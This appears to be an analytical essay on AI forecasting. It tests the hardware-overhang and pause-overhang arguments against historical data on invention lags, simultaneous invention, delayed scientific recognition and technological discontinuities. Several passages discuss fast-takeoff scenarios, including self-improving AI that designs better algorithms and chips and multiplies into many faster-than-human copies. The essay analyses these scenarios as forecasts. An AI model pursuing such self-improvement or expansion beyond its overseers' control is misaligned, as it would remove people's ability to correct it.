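# Ideas that waited for technology: what history says about hardware overhang and sudden jumps in AI

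## The hardware-overhang argument and how history can test it

In AI forecasting, "hardware overhang" means that by the time somebody finds the software for a powerful AI system, far more computing power exists than the system needs. People who expect an overhang argue that AI capability could then rise very suddenly, because data centers would already have the machines to run the new system, possibly in a great many copies. The argument has circulated since at least 2010. Some have cited it as a reason to develop AI faster, and others as a reason not to pause.

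Hardware overhang is also a special case of a common pattern in the history of technology. Somebody describes a machine decades before a light enough engine or a fast enough processor exists, or the parts are available for years before anyone thinks of combining them. Historical records can partly answer whether the eventual arrival of the missing piece produced a jump or only the start of slow improvement.

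### Compute, algorithms, training and running

Compute is the amount of calculation available to train or run an AI system. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes it in practice as specialized chips plus the data centers and electricity needed to run them. The algorithm is the design of the model and the method used to train it. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute an algorithm needs to reach a given level of performance. A lab can therefore get a better system by using more compute or by finding a more efficient algorithm.

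Labs use compute first to train a model and then to run it. Training, which happens before release, adjusts the model's internal numbers against a very large body of data and takes an enormous amount of calculation. Running the finished model, called inference, takes much less per copy. A reader commenting on *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman's essay for the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, guessed that OpenAI needed about 10,000 graphics chips (GPUs) to train GPT-4, while about eight can run it. If that is roughly right, the machines that finish training a model can then run more than a thousand copies of it. Much of the worry about overhang comes from this gap.

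### Three claims under one name

Stein-Perlman observes that "overhang" has many meanings and adopts another, defining it as how far leading labs could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and had permission. *Cruxes for overhang* treats orders of magnitude of training compute as the natural unit for this. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* reports "minimal compute overhang" as one side's evidence that AI development is currently going well, so the term there refers to present slack rather than a future jump. Most uses of the term express one of three claims, and the historical evidence bears on each differently.

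The original hardware-overhang argument concerns hardware that becomes good enough before anyone has the idea needed to use it. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarizes a conversation with Carl Shulman about it. If hardware is what limits AI, the first human-level system will use about as much compute as its builders can afford, leaving little for extra copies, and further growth will have to wait for more hardware. If the limit is software, meaning rare insights that do not come much faster when more people look for them, hardware will keep improving past the point where it would have been enough. When the insight finally comes, those who have it can run many copies of the system at once, or faster or bigger versions. Sandberg concludes that an early arrival should be fairly smooth and a late one sharp, and that it is hard to argue coherently for a late and smooth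 one.

*Why we need friendly AI* (2014), an article in the philosophy journal *Think*, adds that copies of the new minds could soon outnumber people and might run thousands or millions of times faster than human minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom built the idea into a model in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, the model sets the rate of change in a system's intelligence equal to "optimization power" (the effort going into improving it) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to improve). Recalcitrance could be very low if one last key insight arrives when everything else is ready, and a project could then grow by orders of magnitude just by buying machines.

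AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) gives the definition that people now tend to quote. There is an overhang if, by the time the software for powerful AI exists, people can divert enough existing hardware to run many such systems. The hardware need not be idle, since people can divert it from other uses. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes a market in which demand for AI compute exceeds supply and rental prices for four-year-old chips have soared. Such a market has no stock of unused machines, but there could still be an overhang in AI Impacts' sense, because a much better system could displace the work the chips do now.

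In the reverse case, an idea waits for hardware or some other input. An idea is latent if somebody has stated the design or method but nobody can make it work usefully yet. The enabling input is whatever has to arrive first, such as a material, component, machine, dataset or discovery. If the methods behind today's AI are already sufficient for human-level systems and only need more compute, they are a latent idea, and any jump would come from hardware.

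The remaining claim is about pauses. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (Heninger, 2023) presents it through a thought experiment in which a policy bans all progress in AI capabilities everywhere for five years and then lapses completely. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can immediately train with far more compute than before, and progress is extremely fast for a while. This stored-up progress is a pause overhang.

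Stein-Perlman points out that this requires two things: the restriction must end suddenly (or labs must find a way around it), and labs must be able to catch up to where they would have been. At one extreme, labs fully catch up once the pause ends. At the other, progress resumes at its old rate, and a two-year pause delays it by two years. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where, and suggests asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it with the same amount of compute in 2018. If only slightly weaker, then progress comes mostly from compute, and labs could make up most of the lost progress after a pause. If much weaker, then progress comes mostly from know-how, which partly stops accumulating when the big training runs stop. Full catch-up looks even less likely because a pause would also hold back the revenue, investment,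 staff and data that AI progress brings in.

Gan's model shows how an overhang builds up if compute is all that matters and it quadruples every year. A lab that starts on time needs half of its compute to follow its original schedule. If it starts a year late, it can follow that schedule exactly with one eighth. In Gan's model, the lab spends the difference on safety research. If it spent the difference on capabilities instead, it would run ahead of the old schedule, which is the case that regulators who dislike overhangs have in mind.

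People arguing about policy can easily slip from one of these claims to another. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* complains that people often don't make clear whether they think a pause would do net harm or merely help less than it seems to. Another version of the argument is that labs should race ahead now so that the smartest systems always use a large part of the world's compute and no surplus builds up. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, note that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman gave this reason in 2023 and then set about building far more computing hardware, which by the same reasoning makes the surplus larger.

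### Four dates

We can compare an aeroplane with a neural network by finding the same four dates for each: when somebody first stated the idea clearly, when the last enabling input became available, when the first useful version worked, and when the technology was in wide use.

The waiting time is the number of years from the statement of the idea to the arrival of the last input. The invention lag is the number of years from that input to the first useful version. Diffusion is the spread from the first useful version to wide use. A latent idea has a long waiting time. When the hardware comes before the idea, the waiting time is zero or negative and the invention lag is long. A technology can also have both a long waiting time and a long invention lag, if the last input for an old idea arrives and nobody builds a useful version for another twenty years.

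Warning time is a separate quantity. It is the number of years between a named public signal that a capability was coming and the capability's arrival. A sudden jump with ten years of warning poses a very different problem from a gradual rise that nobody noticed.

The second date, when the last necessary input became available, is hard to determine. An engine may exist for years before it is light enough, or a chip before it is cheap enough, and telling which input came last usually takes hindsight. An error in this date makes the waiting time too long and the invention lag too short, or the reverse, so small differences in either are weak evidence.

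### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures discontinuities in a way that works across very different technologies. A discontinuity is a step above the past trend, and its size is the number of years of earlier progress it equals, minus the years that actually passed. In AI Impacts' example, a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new development then takes it to 800. The 200-unit increase equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

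As a formula, for a trend that grows by *r* units a year:

discontinuity = (new value − old value) / *r* − years elapsed

For a quantity that multiplies by a factor *g* each year, the first term becomes log(new value / old value) / log *g*. Treating the same example as exponential growth of a third of a percent a year shrinks the step from 95 years to about 81. AI Impacts' researchers chose the shape of each trend by judgment, leaning toward exponential in ambiguous cases. They count a step of more than ten years as substantial and one of more than a hundred as large. They call a discontinuity "robust" only if it clearly departs from an established trend, rather than being an odd point in sparse or noisy data.

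This measure leaves out metrics that go from zero to something, because the first scooter would count as infinitely many years of progress in the number of scooters. More importantly for pauses, a complete catch-up scores zero, even if a quantity stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once. So a survey of discontinuities could miss every pause overhang in history, and testing whether pauses cause overhangs requires comparing growth rates before and after the pause.

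### How many years one idea is worth

The same arithmetic gives a simple model of what an insight can do. Suppose that performance depends only on effective compute, which the slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* defines as compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. An insight cuts the compute needed for a given performance by a factor *k*. Affordable compute grows by a factor *g* each year. Without the insight, builders would have reached the same performance after *n* years, where *g* multiplied by itself *n* times equals *k*. Therefore

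*n* = log *k* / log *g*

If compute doubles every two years, its annual growth factor *g* is about 1.41. An insight that cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of 100 is then equivalent to log 100 / log 1.41, or about 13, years of hardware progress.

A two-year doubling is roughly what a fixed budget buys as chips improve. AI budgets have not been fixed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, and that changes the answer a good deal:

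| Compute saving (*k*) | Years of progress if compute doubles every two years | Years of progress if compute grows 4.1-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 4.9 |

To pass AI Impacts' ten-year mark, an insight needs a 32-fold saving in the slow world and about a 1.3 million-fold saving in the fast one. Rapid growth in compute makes it hard for any single idea to stand out, so the same idea would stand out more if it came after spending had leveled off. Second Thoughts reports a conventional view that AI will use most of the world's advanced chip manufacturing by 2030, after which compute cannot keep growing at its current rate. This partly supports Sandberg's point that a later breakthrough would cause a sharper jump, though for a different reason.

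Measuring insights in years of progress may make the fast world look better than it is, however, because an insight worth 3.3 years still brings a great deal of change if it takes effect within a month.

The model also treats *k* as a constant, but Gundlach and colleagues find that it sometimes isn't. They compared the transformer, the 2017 design behind current language models, with the LSTM, the older kind of network it displaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest performance target and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2017's training runs gives a factor of about 77. If compute doubles every two years, the same idea is therefore worth six years of compute growth or twelve and a half, depending on how much compute its users have. Such an idea can start as a small improvement on small machines and become a large one as compute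 grows, which would look gradual even though the eventual *k* is big.

Ordinary algorithmic progress shrinks the figures again. If methods normally improve by a factor *a* each year, the old trend already includes that improvement, and the denominator becomes log(*g* × *a*). Gundlach and colleagues cite a published estimate of a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 4.1 gives about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold insight is worth two years. But they could account for less than a hundredfold of the improvement at small scales, so the 2.5-fold rate probably doesn't hold for everyone.

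A latent idea follows a different pattern. The input it depends on improves slowly until a method based on the idea overtakes the older one. The two methods perform equally well at that point, so the best available performance starts to rise faster but doesn't jump. One could even predict the crossover from a trend for the input and a rough idea of the level required.

A jump could still happen in two ways. Performance might rise so sharply around the required level of input that the device does nothing useful at 95 percent of that level and a great deal at 105 percent. Or people might not notice when the input passes that level. If the input improves by a factor of *g* a year through an invention lag of *L* years, the first version starts with *g* to the power *L* times the input it needs. For example, if the input doubles every two years and nobody notices for ten years, the first version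 has 32 times what the idea needed. This surplus is the hardware overhang, so the invention lag is the interval to look at when judging how large an overhang could get.

### Why expect a jump at all

None of this shows how large *k* is likely to be for AI. The reasons for expecting a large value are mostly theoretical, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas) collects them with replies. AI Impacts found none of them convincing but treated the question as open.

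One reason is that intelligence may be simple. If only a few steps lead to it, each step has to be large. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) makes the most developed recent case for this. The human cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units and looks more or less like one uniform learning algorithm. The design of the whole brain fits into a small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people used this same brain design to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple core of intelligence, that language models lack it, and that a system built on it could train on something like a single gaming GPU, with a thousand times less compute than language models used in 2022. Getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years.

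AI Impacts replies that society has invented many simple things, yet its own survey of past trends found that large discontinuities are rare. Byrnes concedes that they are rare but offers exceptions that someone could have found much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. AI Impacts did not sort past inventions by how simple they were, which leaves a real gap in its reply. It says it would find the argument compelling given strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple, together with evidence that very simple innovations tend to cause jumps. Byrnes's case is also incomplete, because the brain shows that an efficient algorithm exists but not that researchers will find it all at once, without first building versions that only partly work. The case also depends on language models stalling short of general intelligence, a question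 Byrnes expects events to settle quite soon.

Another reason to expect a sudden jump is that AI systems can be copied. Once one advanced system exists, making a million copies costs little, and the hardware that trained it can run them. AI Impacts answers with the example of an audio player. People can copy a new player onto a great many computers, but on each computer it only replaces a slightly worse one, and people switch gradually because they already have a player. Copying can therefore amplify a jump that has already happened, but it cannot create one.

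This seems right as far as it goes, and it is the most damaging reply to the simple form of the hardware claim. But it depends on the slightly worse predecessor already being in wide use, which is the point in dispute. Around 2018, AI Impacts granted that if human-level software appeared then, with nothing close to it beforehand, it would spread fast and cause a discontinuity. Byrnes expects the predecessors of the decisive system to stay in the laboratory, obscure and not very useful, until shortly before that system arrives. If so, there would be no near-equal in use for the new system to replace.

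*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues against Bostrom that any promising AI would already be running near the limit of available hardware, because researchers who held back would be giving up profit. A commenter in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* suggests that the right algorithm may be so unlike earlier ones that it does not work at all until suddenly it does. The same commenter notes that the sudden change in the algorithm would then need its own explanation, which the surplus hardware cannot provide. However, researchers can profit from the extra hardware only if they know how to use it, and the original claim is that they don't.

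Yudkowsky and Soares, who think racing ahead on AI would be suicidal, argue that intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual by human standards but quick by evolutionary ones, and the change to industrial society was quicker still. Both happened too fast for other animals to adapt. They add that an AI that needs a sizable share of the world's compute might still be clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, which could soon lead to a thousand smarter-than-human AIs that think thousands of times faster than people. The plan of keeping all hardware busy would then fail to prevent a sudden jump.

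AI Impacts doubts the evolutionary comparison because evolution was not selecting for the things people turned out to be good at, and human success may owe more to language and shared knowledge than to individual brains. It also argues more generally that makers will spend more to reach a more valuable level of performance. If guns became a hundred times more useful at 500 meters per second, and existing guns reached only 100, makers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach 500. The new gun would be much better but also much more expensive, so value for money would barely jump even if speed did.

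That reply works only if people can see the threshold in advance and spend money to get closer to it. A gun maker can aim for 500 meters per second, but nobody has a comparable figure for intelligence. AI Impacts calls its argument theoretical and does not know how well the evidence supports it. Its supporting example is nuclear weapons, which were a jump in explosive power per unit of weight but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. That is little comfort to someone worried about safety, because the jump in explosive power was what mattered.

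Of the arguments for a sudden jump, history can do least to settle the one about self-improving AI. AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate, and asks for a quantitative reason to think this one is different. Past technologies can supply a base rate for how often feedback loops dominate, but it may not carry over to AI, because few of those technologies automated the research on their successors.

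### What would count as evidence

Each claim implies something about the four dates and the size of the step, so past cases can be evidence for or against it. Chess allows something closer to an experiment, because modern programs can run on old machines.

| Claim | Findings that would support it | Findings that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware waits for an idea, then capability jumps | Long invention lags while the inputs kept improving; first versions far ahead of anything before them on a measure people already cared about; new software that works well on much older machines | Short invention lags; feeble first versions that took years to beat the older method; new software that loses most of its advantage on old machines |
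| An idea waits for hardware, then capability jumps | Steps of more than ten years soon after the last input arrived; devices useless just below a threshold and very useful just above it | Long waiting times that end in a bend, with performance afterwards rising about as fast as the input |
| Hardware improves during a pause, then capability catches up | Growth after a stop that is faster than before it, until the old trend resumes | Growth that resumes at the old rate from where it stopped |

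AI Impacts collected its cases by asking for technologies that might have jumped, so its sample leans heavily toward discontinuities. A low count in such a sample would be fairly strong evidence that jumps are rare, but a high count would mean little. Invention histories have a different bias, since they mostly leave out latent ideas that never got the missing input they needed. They can show what happened when ideas did get that input, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely any given idea is to get it.

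## How long inventions waited once they were possible

If people usually find an idea soon after it becomes workable, little surplus hardware can build up before they do. A large overhang in AI would then be unusual.

The economist Alex Tabarrok describes ideas that somebody could have found much earlier, but nobody did, as "behind their time". Examples in Tabarrok's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, include experimental economics and randomized clinical trials. The post contrasts these with ideas ahead of their time, which have long waiting times, such as Charles Babbage's mechanical computer or Leonardo da Vinci's helicopter. It also describes ideas of their time, which are "in the air" and which several people often reach at once, as happened with the telephone and calculus. Only ideas behind their time can leave an overhang, and Tabarrok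 thinks real cases are rare, because a closer look sometimes turns up a missing precursor.

### Potter's dates for 166 inventions

Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, tried to measure the lag between an invention becoming possible and being made in *How long do we wait for new inventions?* (2026). Potter took about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which is supposed to include only inventions with a profound, global and lasting effect. Potter then asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 when each one first became possible.

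Potter used two dates for when an invention became possible. The earliest plausible date is when somebody could conceivably have made it. The earliest straightforward date, usually later, is when making it would have been fairly easy. Of the 166 inventions Potter dated, 64% appeared within 50 years of the earliest plausible date, and 90% within 50 years of the earliest straightforward date.

Tabarrok finds this reassuring and concludes that people tend to invent useful things quite quickly once they can. The aeroplane is typical, with a lag of roughly fifteen years. The stethoscope, general anesthesia and reinforced concrete are among the inventions that waited longest. The Jacquard loom (which weaves patterns automatically) and canning also came late, but with somewhat shorter lags.

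Tabarrok's conclusion fits the straightforward dates better than the plausible ones. The plausible date is more relevant to an overhang, because a surplus starts to build up as soon as an exceptional effort could have succeeded. Measured from that date, the conclusion has many exceptions, since about 60 of the 166 inventions took more than half a century.

Tabarrok asks whether the outliers have a pattern but doesn't offer one. None of them is an obvious case in which a crucial component doubled in power every few years while the idea was missing. The first stethoscope was a rolled-up sheet of paper. Doctors could have had it much earlier, but the delay did not make the first one any better, because better paper does little to improve a stethoscope. A long invention lag produces an overhang only if the input keeps improving and the invention can use the improvement. Even the clearest examples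 of ideas that came later than they could have may therefore be poor precedents for a jump in AI.

### How far to trust the dates

A language model trained on historians' accounts will probably repeat the standard story of each invention, including any mistakes in it. Potter published the prompt and full output for every invention, so anyone can check a date, though doing so properly takes specialist knowledge.

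The estimated lags could be too long or too short. If the model omits an obscure part that an invention needed, the earliest possible date will be too early and the lag too long. Hindsight can make the lag too short, because someone who knows how an invention came about may treat every step as necessary when an inventor could have managed without some of them. It isn't obvious which error is more common.

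The choice between the two dates matters at least as much, since counting from the straightforward date instead of the plausible one moves about 43 inventions from over 50 years to under 50. The missing dates matter less. If all of the roughly 24 undated inventions had taken more than 50 years, the share that took under 50 would fall from 64% to about 56% counting from the plausible date, and from 90% to about 79% counting from the straightforward date.

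A more serious problem is that the list contains only successes. It leaves out an idea that became workable in 1900 but that nobody had thought of by 1970, and nobody knows how many such ideas there are. If there were one for every invention Potter dated, and each had already gone unused for more than 50 years, the 64% would fall to 32%. This bias makes lags look shorter than they are, and a better language model would not remove it.

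The list also leaves out proposals that never worked, so someone in 1850 with a list of promising but unbuilt machines could not have used Potter's percentages to predict how many would exist by 1900.

### Showing that an input was really missing

Jason Crawford, who writes the blog The Roots of Progress, became interested in delayed inventions after asking why people waited so long for the bicycle. His essay *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”* sets out what evidence claims about such delays need.

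Crawford describes a gold standard for arguing that an invention could not have come before a certain input. People should have had strong reasons to want the invention, and several should have already tried to build it, some of them producing working machines. Those machines should have fallen measurably short in some practical respect that the new input greatly improved. Crawford thinks the electronic computer meets this standard, with the vacuum tube as the input.

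The opposite claim, that people could have had an invention much earlier, is harder to establish because it requires ruling out every part, material and manufacturing process as the obstacle. Crawford learned this from the bicycle. Its earliest forerunner seemed to need only wood and iron tires, both ancient technologies, until Nick Szabo pointed out that it reportedly also had brass ball bearings, which are much newer and may have been essential for reducing friction.

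Crawford also insists that an invention has to be practical. In the first century Hero of Alexandria described a small ball that spun when steam escaped from it. According to an analysis Crawford cites, James Watt's engine produced a quarter of a million times more torque. Some people conclude from Hero's device that the Romans could have had steam power, but counting it as a steam engine gives an invention lag of many centuries for something that nobody could yet have built.

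A language model's estimates for 166 inventions are unlikely to meet this standard. They are more useful for showing the general picture than for settling any single case.

Some delay is normal even when nothing is missing. Someone has to hear about the new input, think of a use for it, find money and helpers, and work through failed versions. Crawford is therefore not surprised by a gap of a decade or more between a key technology and a commercial product, or of two or three decades if the input is a scientific discovery. A later essay, *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?*, adds that the delay should be counted only from when there is also a market. The normal delay is many years for a recent invention, several decades for one from the eighteenth or nineteenth century, and centuries for an earlier one. More than a decade passed between Alexander Fleming's discovery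 of penicillin and its development into a drug. The first successful ride-hailing apps came several years after the first popular smartphones.

In Crawford's model, the length of the delay depends on how much research effort there is, how quickly researchers communicate, how big the opportunity is, and whether people disapprove of the work. Present-day AI is close to the extreme on the first three, which gives some reason to expect shorter lags in AI than in Potter's sample, most of which comes from a world with far fewer researchers.

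Crawford's model also weakens one of Byrnes's examples of a late invention, wheels on suitcases. Crawford agrees that the gap was long but sees little to explain, because wheeled luggage is a niche product and few people were looking for it. A delay in a major industry would be better evidence, and the flying shuttle, a weaving device from 1733, appears to be an example. In an analysis included in The Roots of Progress's list of possible late inventions, the historian Anton Howes found no technological, economic, legal or social barrier to inventing it earlier.

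Crawford has since become less impressed by long gaps in general, and could not immediately think of one that the model fails to explain. That may be partly because the model is flexible. A reader of the later essay objected that social conditions can account for any delay, which makes the theory difficult to falsify. Crawford had suggested that an economics student could fit the model to data and identify the outliers. Without a test like that, the model offers plausible explanations for past delays more than it predicts them.

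### Inventors who arrived together

Simultaneous invention suggests a short wait, even when nobody can date the missing input. If two people independently build the same thing within a few years of each other, it probably had not been possible for long, or somebody else would have built it first. Crawford treats this as the limiting case, where the pressure to solve a problem is so strong that the invention comes almost as soon as it is possible.

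Potter counted such cases in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), using a list of about 190 inventions from the same timeline. For 105 of them, more than one person or team had described a workable design, seriously tried to build the invention, or succeeded. For 72, or 38%, more than one had succeeded or come close. The rate varied little from 1800 to 1970, or among electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions.

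The 72 are the better evidence for short lags. The larger number includes people who described an invention long before anyone could make it, such as Julius Lilienfeld, who filed a patent for something like a transistor in 1926. Bell Labs discovered his filing when it tried to patent its own transistor in 1948. Lilienfeld's device almost certainly couldn't have been built with the materials of the 1920s, so the case shows a long waiting time but isn't evidence about the invention lag. Repeated attempts can also mean that a problem is hard, as with the mechanical reaper, which inventors in England and Scotland attempted more than 30 times between 1786 and 1831.

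The laser is a clear example of a short wait. *The Birth of the Laser* (Bromberg, 1988) dates the idea to late 1957 and reports five working versions by the end of 1960.

Potter's rate applies to famous inventions, and the rates for ordinary research are very different. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure independent discovery in broad samples. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the chance of being beaten during a project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where a central database records finished work before publication, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Formal disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of US patents.

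These rates imply long lags. Clancy calculates that if an idea's original discoverer gives up, and the chance that somebody else finds it is 2% to 3% a year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody finds it in the next 20 years. If the annual chance is 10%, which Clancy considers plausible for an important idea, that figure falls to 12%. At a constant rate, the average wait would be about 40 years for an ordinary idea and 10 for an important one.

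The Cold War was one of a few natural tests. Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation, and some discoveries on one side remained unknown on the other for decades. The mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. After the isolation ended, Soviet researchers turned out to have done a lot of work on such problems.

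Whether people can tell in advance that an idea is important seems to matter most. The proteins that looked most valuable beforehand attracted far more research groups than the typical protein. Clancy concludes that the weak point is ideas whose importance is clear only afterwards, since few people work on them. This finding favors the hardware-overhang argument most. AI as a whole is obviously valuable, but a particular route to it may not look promising, and Byrnes expects the decisive insight to come from such a route. Potter's list includes inventions whose importance was clear only later, such as electrical induction, and the overall rate of multiple invention is still high, but Potter calls this weak evidence because the analysis doesn't separate these inventions from the rest.

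### Papers that nobody cited for decades

Citation records include neglected ideas that never succeeded as well as those that eventually did. Researchers who study citations call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it gets almost no attention for years and then suddenly gets a great deal.

Van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, made the first large count of papers that were rarely cited for years and then cited often, using a database of about 20 million articles published since 1980. Van Raan classed a paper as in "deep sleep" if it averaged at most one citation a year for five to ten years, and then counted its citations over the next four years. Of about a million articles from 1988, only 48 spent ten years in deep sleep and then got more than 20 citations in the next four.

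The number of such papers falls steeply with both the length of the sleep and the strength of the revival:

number of papers ∝ (years asleep)^−2.7 × (citations while asleep)^2.5 × (citations after waking)^−6.6

With the other quantities fixed, doubling the length of the sleep makes a revival about 6.5 times rarer, and doubling the strength of the revival makes it almost 100 times rarer. But Van Raan fitted this relationship to sleeps of five to ten years, so it may not hold for much longer ones.

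The most extreme case in the study is a 1986 physics paper by Larry Romans on supergravity, which got no citations for ten years and then 64 in the next four. The revival began with a 1995 paper by Joseph Polchinski, who had independently rediscovered Romans's result. A colleague of Polchinski's then remembered the older paper. Cases like this can make forgotten ideas look more useful than they were, because the result had already been found again without the earlier work.

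Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, wanted a measure without arbitrary cutoffs. They applied it to about 22 million papers from the natural and social sciences, over more than a century. Their "beauty coefficient" compares a paper's citations with a straight line drawn from its first year to its peak year. If *c*(*t*) is the number of citations at age *t* and *ℓ*(*t*) is the height of the line at that age, then

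*B* = Σ [*ℓ*(*t*) − *c*(*t*)] / max(1, *c*(*t*)), summed from *t* = 0 to the peak year

A paper whose citations grow steadily up to the peak follows the line and scores zero. A paper that gets no citations for ten years (ages 0 to 9) and 20 in the next year scores 90, which puts it in the top 1% of all papers. If it gets none for 20 years before the same peak of 20, it scores 190. The top 1,000 papers all score at least 318, and the highest score is 11,600.

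The scores are continuous, with no natural gap between sleeping beauties and other papers, so any count of sleeping beauties depends on the chosen cutoff. *Waking up science's sleeping beauties*, in the magazine Works in Progress, puts the share implied by this study at least 100 times higher than van Raan's. Both studies can be right, since van Raan looked for extreme cases within a short window. Citations of the 15 highest-scoring papers took off 46 to 101 years after publication.

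Burrell (2005) suggested in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?* that some revivals could be due to chance, because citations arrive partly at random. Ke and colleagues tested something similar on physics papers by reshuffling the citations while keeping them in time order. The highest score after reshuffling was 30, while some real papers scored above 1,700, so chance of that kind can't explain the extreme cases.

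Many of these papers seem to have been recognized late because another field discovered them. For about 80% of the top 1,000, at least three quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline. Ke and colleagues give no equivalent figure for new tools or materials, because that would require examining each paper. Some papers, though, did contain latent ideas that waited for an enabling input. In 1958, William Hummers and Richard Offeman described a way to make graphitic oxide. Citations rose sharply in 2007 because, as Works in Progress explains, the method was useful for making graphene, a new material. Scientific American's *Some of the Best Science Can Slumber for Years* also mentions a new ability to test old theories.

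The top 15 papers suggest that new fields and new tools often arrive together. Eight of the 15 took off between 2002 and 2007, and many of the 15 concern surfaces, thin films, emulsions or tiny particles. A boom in research on very small structures would explain much of this, and that boom brought new instruments, materials and researchers at the same time.

The 80% figure may not apply to sleeping beauties in general. *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince* (Miura, Asatani and Sakata, 2021) matched 36,847 neglected papers with the later paper that seems to have revived each one. The high-impact pairs were more likely to be in the same field. Ke and colleagues looked at all of a paper's citations, while Miura and colleagues looked at the single paper that probably prompted them. Both findings could hold if a specialist revives an idea and outsiders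 then use it.

Few of these papers describe inventions, but many have practical uses. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, identified 389 physics papers that got at most one citation a year for ten years and then at least five a year for the next ten. Just over half (53%) belonged to at least one applied field. The 389 came from more than a million physics papers that were cited just as rarely in their first decade, so roughly one in 2,700 later reached the higher citation rate. Potter's list lacks this kind of denominator. The ratio suggests that a neglected idea picked at random is very unlikely to matter later, but most of the million were probably minor papers rather than unrecognized breakthroughs.

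Citations also measure the use of an idea imperfectly. Citations of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what became principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, rose sharply in 2002, but statisticians had used the method for decades without citing Pearson much. Inventors and scientists may also notice different papers. In a sample of 852,919 biomedical papers, *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) found almost no correlation (0.09) between delayed recognition in patents and in other papers. So citations confirm that useful ideas can go unnoticed for half a century or more, but probably overstate how long they went unused.

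The delays show some signs of shrinking. *The occurrence of ‘Sleeping Beauty’ publications in medical research* cites earlier findings that sleeping beauties in physics, chemistry and engineering now reach their first patent citation sooner than before. Some of this shortening could be an artifact, because recent papers have not had time to show long delays.

### What a short lag means when compute grows quickly

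The evidence suggests that ideas people recognize as valuable wait years or a few decades after they become possible, and AI researchers have strong incentives to be quick. It would be surprising if an obviously promising method had been workable since the 1990s and nobody had tried it. This counts against the largest overhangs people imagine.

But compute can grow a lot during a lag that historians would consider short. If compute doubles every two years, then after a three-year lag the first version has about 2.8 times the compute it needs. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has for training notable models, the first version has about 69 times what it needs after three years, and more than a million times after ten, a lag Crawford considers unsurprising. These are upper limits, since much of the growth came from bigger budgets, which whoever has the new idea may not have. Even so,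 Potter's finding that most inventions arrived within 50 years does little to rule out an overhang in a field where compute can grow this much in three.

When an idea is already known but a necessary input is missing, a large surplus is unlikely to build up, because people are waiting for the input and will start using it almost at once. The capability can therefore appear soon after the input does. Anyone who waits for a working demonstration before taking the idea seriously may have only a few years left to prepare, so it makes more sense to watch the input.

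## How often technologies jump, and what follows a pause

The dates of an invention show how long a surplus could have built up, but not whether the first working version was far ahead of what people used before. AI Impacts spent about five years measuring such jumps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. Heninger later searched the same data for signs that technologies catch up after a pause.

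### How AI Impacts counted jumps

Researchers at AI Impacts started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. The suggestions came from friends and readers, questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty, and Google Images searches for graphs showing abrupt changes. For each suggestion they pursued, the researchers looked for a measure that people might care about and that had a historical record. In practice, they chose measures largely according to what data was available. By the end of 2019, they had not started, or not finished, about fifty of the suggestions.

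Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one step worth more than ten years of earlier progress. There were 88 such steps in all, but only 63 separate events caused them, because some events appear in more than one trend. The Eiffel Tower, for example, appears in more than one trend for the height of structures. Most of the 63 events departed from trends that were too noisy or sparse to extrapolate with confidence.

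The total also depends on the researchers' choice of curve. Two records of British warship size contain 17 of the steps if one expects linear or exponential growth, but none if one fits a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster toward infinity at a fixed date. Because the researchers accepted a new, faster trend only after two fast steps in a row, a single acceleration could count as two jumps.

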